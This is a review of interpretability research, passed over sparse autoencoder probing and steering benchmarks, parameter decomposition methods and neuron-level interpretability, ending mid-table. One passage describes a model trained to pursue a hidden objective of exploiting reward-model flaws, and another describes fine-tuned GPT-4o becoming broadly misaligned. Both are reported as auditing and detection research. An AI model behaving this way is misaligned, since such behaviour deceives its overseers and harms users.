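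An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still saw only the last token. The team then added a competing probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

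This explanation does not account for every positive result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that studies of SAE classifiers also differ in the latents and classifiers they use and in how they combine tokens, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

In a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression could also reveal the mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on examples where the vote and the label differed. A probe trained on wrong labels can learn to reproduce them, which is much harder with a single latent.

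### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering means changing a language model's activations to influence its output, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on steering and concept detection, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, the study took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need them.

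For steering, a language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. A fluent response about the concept that ignores the instruction therefore scores 0 overall.

The alternatives included supervised dictionaries, which have one direction per concept, like an SAE's decoder, but learn each direction from labelled examples. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. The table gives averages over the four layers.

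| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

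Much of the SAE's failure at detection came from bad descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the latent instead, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This was still slightly below difference in means, ReFT-r1 and the linear probe, and no real improvement on a classifier that only counts words. Choosing latents this way didn't help with steering. The linear probe's direction was excellent for detection but even worse than the SAE for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it.

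Wu and colleagues also built supervised dictionaries for about 16,000 concepts, matching the number of latents in a small Gemma Scope SAE. They found these dictionaries cheaper and more effective than SAEs, and a researcher can add a concept without retraining the rest. However, someone has to list the concepts first, and in AxBench that list came from an SAE.

### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. They also considered the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, and a negative result on removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

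They didn't call SAEs useless, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. They recommended that further work focus on known faults of SAEs instead of small gains in reconstruction, and named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared eight SAE designs on their probing tasks and found that newer ones tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

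### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The AxBench result could reflect a poor choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to particular input from latents that influence the output. In an early layer of Gemma 2, one latent fires on the word "primary", but strengthening it only made the model repeat "school". A latent in a later layer promotes the word "hair", and strengthening it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

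To find latents of the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder column promotes most directly. They strengthen the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check how probable the best-ranked of these tokens becomes. Computing this output score takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. The table shows steering scores on Gemma 2 9B with and without filtering latents by output score.

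| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it came from rerunning the benchmark. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain why the rerun scored higher. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their rerun. The filtered score also appears to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. A fair comparison would test every method on the same concepts.

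Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the descriptions instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each latent to the tag that best predicted how often it fired in a post, kept the 50 best matches per site, and removed latents with very low output scores. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but below prompting.

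These concepts were simpler than AxBench's, and prompting also scored higher on them. LoRA might have improved too, but its score comes from the original benchmark. The clearest evidence for better labels is that SAE steering nearly matched prompting on how well responses included the concept, which it had not done with Neuronpedia's labels. Removing the output-score filter made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen still see steering as controlled damage to a model, and consider it more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product.

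How to choose latents for steering remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. Latents with directions similar to a probe's can work about as well as the top-ranked ones. Feature splitting may explain this, since it spreads one concept over several latents.

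### Finding what nobody had specified

In Anthropic's auditing game, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They taught the model about supposed flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, then trained it to exploit them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The successful teams used several techniques, including SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, while the fourth had no access to the model's activations or training data. The game showed that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but not how much they added to the other techniques.

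OpenAI used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause as follows:

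1. They measured the average value of each of 2.1 million latents on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They selected 1,000 candidates from the latents whose values had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
4. They read the texts on which these ten fired most.

The strongest latent activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other latents represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make the model more likely to produce that advice.

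The change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the misalignment test still found 0% misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the data. This suggests that the latent could give early warning of misalignment, although a probe trained on the same models might too.

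Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this audit was relatively easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it, and were comparing two models separated by brief training. A developer looking for an unknown problem would have no such prompts. When the team ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. The team said it had made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but this was a judgement about its own work, not a controlled comparison. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since reused the approach. It took the 200 latents that rose most for each kind of training data and chose among them by hand.

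A third use is to generate hypotheses about a collection of texts, such as what makes people click on a headline. In a method that Rajiv Movva and others introduced in 2025, researchers train an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe what each one responds to. For example, a latent that responds to surprise would give the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks.

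Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word patterns, prompting a language model, or using the embeddings without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Social scientists have begun to adopt the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines it with formal statistical tests, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for other known variables.

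### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these positive results are compatible with the negative ones. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and acts on it, which many methods can do. An SAE has a disadvantage at these tasks because its code can't contain more information about the activation than the activation itself. In hypothesis generation, the researcher has a question and is looking for concepts that answer it. The same is true of attribution graphs, which can show that Claude represents a rhyming word before it writes the line. An SAE is useful for this kind of search because it supplies a long list of specific candidates, which few other methods do.

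An unreliable latent also does less harm when used to discover hypotheses than when used for detection. If a latent for surprise misses some surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who uses the latent to form a hypothesis about surprise can then test that hypothesis without the SAE, by labeling the headlines for surprise directly.

The negative results fit this account well, since all three studies began with a list of concepts. Exceptions include a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and others, in which SAEs did better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a known concept, when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche. The detection gap in AxBench is also exaggerated, because most of it disappeared when the researchers used labels to choose the latent.

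The positive results support the account less evenly. Hypothesis generation is the best evidence because Movva and others compared their SAE method with several alternatives, although Movva also co-wrote the argument. The auditing game and the persona study include no such comparison. Finding faults in a dataset is also discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. However, they had first noticed the faults with the SAE, and they point out that a probe gives one combined pattern while an SAE can separate several.

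Some of the contrast between the two kinds of task may come from how researchers have tested them. Researchers have labels for known concepts, so they can easily build a strong alternative to an SAE and measure the difference. Discovery is harder to score, so they have compared SAEs with fewer strong alternatives there. An auditing game in which otherwise equal teams work with and without an SAE would be a better test.

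Success at discovery is also weak evidence that latents match a language model's features. A latent can lead to a true hypothesis about headlines even if the model that produced the embeddings has no such feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that someone who cares mostly about controlling models could agree with their distinction and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found both patterns in one model, trained on physics data instead of text. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the study's tests for predicting these errors. But the SAE, trained without labels, learned separate latents for clean and auxiliary detector activity, which principal component analysis merged into one direction.

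## Decomposing parameters instead of activations

SAEs and transcoders break down a network's activations, which are the results of its computations, while parameter decomposition breaks down the weights that carry out those computations. Lee Sharkey, one of the main developers of parameter decomposition, also worked on early SAEs.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces. It is usually much wider and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can perform computations that the layer can't. Matching the layer's output therefore doesn't show that the transcoder computes it in the same way. Findings about latents are also hard to turn into edits to the weights or predictions about unfamiliar kinds of text.

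Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix fully describes what the layer does. But a transcoder can keep lowering its loss by adding narrower latents, so its description of the layer grows with the size of the dictionary.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

The 2026 version of parameter decomposition looks for parts with four properties:

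- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column u and a row vᵀ. It measures how far an input x points along v and writes that amount of u to the output, giving (v · x)u. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of such parts:

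W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, which is necessary if the network uses superposition.

For example, a toy network can represent three features in two dimensions by using the three directions from the earlier SAE example, which are 120 degrees apart. Each column of its weight matrix is one of these directions, and each part of the decomposition keeps one column.

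| | Whole matrix | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 | 0, 0, −0.87 |

The network compresses its input with W, expands it with Wᵀ, and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the values before the ReLU are (2, −1, −1) and the output is (2, 0, 0). Removing parts 2 and 3 changes the values before the ReLU to (2, 0, 0), but the output stays the same. It also stays the same if half of part 2 remains. Removing part 1 makes the output zero, so part 1 is the only one the network needs on this input.

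Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would give at most two parts here because the matrix has only two rows, so it could not give each feature its own part.

### The first two methods

Braun and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, published the first method in January 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important parts, an average of k per input, much as BatchTopK does with latents, and trains those parts to reproduce the original output. Other loss terms make the parts add up to the original weights and penalise high-rank parts.

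The method recovered the known parts of several toy networks, including one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. But every part was as large as the whole network, so memory use could grow roughly with the square of the network's size. The results also depended heavily on k, and nobody would know the correct k for a real model. Finally, the method uses gradients to estimate what happens when a part is removed, and these estimates are only rough.

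Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size parts with rank-one parts of single matrices, which take far less memory. They also replaced the gradients and the fixed k with a learned estimate of each part's causal importance, g. A value of 0 means that the network doesn't need the part on this input, and a value of 1 means that it needs all of it. During training, the method multiplies each part by

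m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can keep any share of its strength. If g is 0.4, between 40% and 100% of the part remains. Training penalises any change in the network's output, which pushes g up for parts that matter. A separate penalty on g pushes it down wherever possible.

On two versions of the toy model of superposition, the first method's parts were about 11% and 7% too small, a form of shrinkage, while the new method's parts were within 1% of the right size. The new method also corrected an earlier conclusion about the network with 100 functions. The first method had split that network's output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. The new one found 50 rank-one parts that the network used together, as if they were one larger part. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result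 to a badly chosen k.

### Why the choice of ablations matters

A decomposition has to be tested by removing different combinations of the unneeded parts, because removing them all at once can miss an invented split. Suppose the true matrix is a single part, P. A decomposition could contain two copies of P, one marked as important on French text and the other on English text, and a third part equal to −P that is never important. The three add up to P, and the important copy alone always gives the right output. But removing only −P on a French text leaves both copies of P, so the output doubles.

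The same requirement deals with parts that cancel out. Suppose one part raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both count as important.

Random ablations can miss bad combinations because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose a model has 100 supposedly unneeded parts, half of which raise a word's score by 0.1 each and half of which lower it by 0.1 each. Removing a random fraction of each part typically changes the score by about 0.3, while removing only the 50 that lower it raises the score by 5. The April 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a search for the values of r that do the most damage.

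An unrestricted search would be too strict because, in superposition, even unused parts contribute some interference, and the search could line up all this noise in one direction, as in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch faults that affect many inputs, so they restrict the search. In evaluation, it must use the same values of r for every text in a batch. In training, it carries its values over from one batch to the next. They have no firm answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

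VPD also discourages a single rank-one part from serving two unrelated purposes. Suppose a part is important on 500 of 1,000 tokens and could be split into two parts that are each important on 250. The basic penalty on g is the same either way. VPD adds a penalty proportional to f log₂(1 + f) for a part that is important on f tokens, which grows slightly faster than f. This expression is about 4,480 for the combined part and 3,990 in total for the two separate ones, so training favours the split.

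### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these parts per token.

With all parts in place, the prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Randomly ablating unneeded parts raised it to 2.84. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after 12% of its pretraining.

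The decomposition is less accurate when the ablations are chosen by searching for the most damaging ones. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are therefore essential to the model, so the requirement that any combination be removable holds only approximately.

### Comparison with transcoders

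To compare VPD with transcoders, the team replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in prediction loss. There is no obvious common unit of sparsity, so they used three:

- **Active units per module:** latents in a transcoder, or parts in one weight matrix.
- **Active units per MLP output:** this allows for cross-layer latents that write to several layers, and for the two matrices that VPD splits in each MLP layer.
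- **Active parameters:** the total size of the active units. Leaving out constants, a per-layer latent in this model has 1,536 parameters. A VPD part of an MLP matrix has 3,840, as does a cross-layer latent that starts in the first layer.

By all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity. But the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained on the model's final output, while these transcoders were trained on the output of each MLP layer.

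The team then also trained transcoders on the final output, in three ways. In the first two, transcoders replaced all the MLP layers together, and each read either the original model's activations or activations altered by the transcoders before it. In the third, each per-layer transcoder was trained separately, with the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders trained in the first two ways. The rise was smallest when the test setup matched the training setup.

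| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The results for transcoders trained separately depended less on the test, but these transcoders still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. VPD no longer led overall, but its results hardly depended on the test. Transcoders trained on altered activations had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves prediction but makes them describe each layer less accurately. This supports the objection that a replacement can perform well without computing in the same way as the original. The objection applies most strongly to transcoders trained on the final output, which is not how researchers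 usually train them.

None of the three measures includes the network that determines which parts are important. In VPD, this is a separate transformer that takes in activations from every layer and every token, including later tokens. By contrast, whether a transcoder latent fires depends on the activation the transcoder takes as input. VPD's count of active parts is a fair measure of how many weights the model needs on an input, but it excludes the computation needed to identify them.

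The team tested interpretability by giving a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided that the team ignored importance values below 0.1. They scored better than transcoders trained on the final output.

### Feature splitting and random seeds

VPD had a clearer advantage on feature splitting. When the team increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The requirement about removing any combination of parts should produce this result, since invented narrow parts disrupt inputs that don't need them.

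A second test is less convincing. The team measured the share of units in a smaller decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one. It was 57% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. However, VPD's parts often have no close match in another run, which would also keep the figure low.

When the team repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average similarity between a part and its best match in another run was 0.48 for the directions that parts write and 0.52 for those they read. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Transcoders trained on the final output scored only 0.44 (per-layer) and 0.35 (cross-layer), so VPD's training objective may partly explain its low similarity. VPD seems to find a similar number of parts in each run, but not the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

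### Attention and editing

Anthropic's attribution graphs copy a model's attention patterns without explaining them. VPD can split the attention calculation itself, because it treats attention matrices like any others. An attention head scores how much one token should attend to an earlier one by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key, computed from the earlier one. If x and y are the activations of the two tokens, the score is a sum over pairs of query and key parts:

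score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (vᵢ · x)(uᵢ · uⱼ′)(vⱼ′ · y)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ belong to a query part, and uⱼ′ and vⱼ′ belong to a key part. (The formula leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens.)

In the model's second layer, one such pair makes tokens attend to those just before them. It operates in several heads, most strongly in one. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour. Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and combines with key parts for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Studying one head at a time would have split these mechanisms between heads.

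Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict "o" next, turning every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. LoRA fine-tuning with 10 examples caused fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere, and with 947 examples it caused fewer in both places. The team says it picked a favourable case. The experiment shows that a person can use a part to change the weights in a planned way, but not that this is better than fine-tuning when examples are available.

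### Cost and tuning

VPD takes a lot of compute for such a small model. The decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder. Each training step also includes several steps of the search for damaging ablations.

The method also has many settings. Its loss has five terms, which cover random ablations, adversarial ablations, the number of important parts, their frequency, and the difference between the parts' sum and the original weights. A new model usually requires adjusting six settings, three of which need extensive tuning.

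The meaning of "simple" is also unsettled. Rank and frequency are only proxies for how simple a part's computation is, and a mechanism may involve several rank-one parts in different matrices. The team developed a way to group these parts but rarely used it.

### Transcoders as parameter decompositions

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the two approaches have more in common than their names suggest. In their September paper, they write the output of a decomposed matrix as

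ŷ = sum over all parts of gᵢ(vᵢ · x)uᵢ

In VPD, a separate network determines gᵢ. If gᵢ is instead 1 whenever vᵢ · x is positive and 0 otherwise, each term becomes ReLU(vᵢ · x)uᵢ. The sum is then a transcoder without its constants, with vᵢ as a latent's encoder row and uᵢ as its decoder column.

The paper's own method, ASPD, lies between the two. It trains an SAE-like code on the residual stream and pairs each latent with a part of the weight matrix. When a latent is active, its part is switched on. The parts must reproduce the matrix's output directly, so training doesn't depend on signals from the end of a deep network.

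Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three language models and tested the parts with the odd-one-out task, where guessing scores 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder on one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD did 6.7 times as well as removing random parts and the transcoder 2.5 times as well, while VPD did no better than random.

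These results raise serious concerns about scaling VPD, but they aren't conclusive. Cao and colleagues used the same main VPD loss weights for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tuning them for each one. However, the conclusions held for a variant that adjusted its sparsity penalty automatically. The editing test also used an SAE to define its target features, which may favour methods built around activations.

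ASPD has also been used on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. Some of the parts it found match the known roles of several attention heads in predicting "Bob" as the recipient of Alice's snack. Removing one pair of query and key parts suppressed the attention pattern that the pair seemed to produce.

The algebra only partly closes the gap between decomposing parameters and decomposing activations. In it, a transcoder decomposes a single matrix, whereas an ordinary transcoder replaces a whole MLP layer, with two or more matrices and a nonlinearity between them. Neither ASPD nor the recast transcoder requires the parts to add up to the weights, or the unneeded parts to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements and found mixed or negative effects on their metrics. But according to Bushnaq and colleagues, these requirements tie the parts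 to the original computation and prevent feature splitting. The interpretability and editing scores don't measure either of these effects.

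## Returning to individual neurons

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into new parts, but an MLP layer is already divided into neurons. Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries in 2023 largely because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to interpret. Arora and colleagues questioned this view in January 2026 in their work on sparse neuron circuits. Researchers in several studies that autumn went further, arguing that most neurons in current language models are interpretable. If they are right, the original reason for training sparse dictionaries is much weaker.

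### The case against superposition

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons. Cammarata helped find some of the evidence that first made superposition popular.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers studied before they turned to language models. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames mainly on faults in the architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the same size and training data, and 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts (cars in general instead of one kind of car), not the combinations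 of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

The best-known example of superposition also came from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector that fed into a set of dog neurons and concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

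The essay attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it responded to unrelated text.

Neurons in most current language models can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or "poles", as separate units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on the definition of one job and on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The 2023 result in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 came from a one-layer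 model and a different rubric, so the contrast with 90% could be due to better models, better tools or a looser standard.

Other work on image classifiers supports alternatives to individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons into cleaner parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, another early image classifier, better than neurons did. Cammarata's argument is compatible with messy neurons in old architectures, so these results are weak evidence about current architectures.

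Even if superposition is the wrong explanation, neurons may still be hard to interpret. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles without lining up with individual neurons. With two neurons and features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features, although the network has as many dimensions as features.

### Goodfire's tests and the replies

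Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the claim more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on each token, which raised the language model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" with similar roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They included random-direction baselines in this part of the study, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

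Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions in three tests:

- **Detection:** it predicted whether a neuron fires in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** it estimated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
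- **Synthesis:** it wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass, since random text rarely resembles the text that activates a particular neuron. The simulation test is better evidence because a vague description would give poor estimates, but this test covers only strong activations.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a critic writing as testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts were used to obtain the results. Success on ordinary text may not be enough, because developers want interpretability tools to explain unexpected behaviour. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

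inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures come from one model. The post measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so this is about 4,600 neurons per layer, far too many for a person to read for every token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models.

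The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

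All of this is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a model could use hundreds of thousands of them on a single token, which would make a full explanation of its prediction very long. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead looks at what each neuron contributes to the output. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted this vector with the J-lens, an Anthropic method that uses the average effect of a layer's activations on later computation to read out the concepts those activations represent.

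One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This standard differs from Cammarata's because a neuron can pass it while firing on many unrelated kinds of text. To test their interpretations, they switched neurons off or moved the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

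In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Unlike SAE latents, neurons need no dictionary. They were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, as SAE latents had been in earlier tests. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

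### Transcoder latents that match neurons

To match transcoder latents with neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski had to allow for the gated MLP layers of current models, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

g = w₁ · x, u = w₂ · x

activation = σ(g) × u

The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so strong activations are close to g × u. If g is 3, a u of 2 gives about 6 and a u of −2 gives about −6. When g and u are similar in size, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of w₁ and w₂ on its positive side and to their difference on its negative side. Each side therefore has one input direction and one output direction, as a latent does.

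A latent matches a neuron if its encoder row and decoder column both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with that neuron's directions. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 signed neurons per layer and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, so the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.09. These matches are therefore not accidental.

The table shows the results for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with about 262,000 latents, two-thirds of the way through each model.

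| Language model | Latents that match a neuron | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
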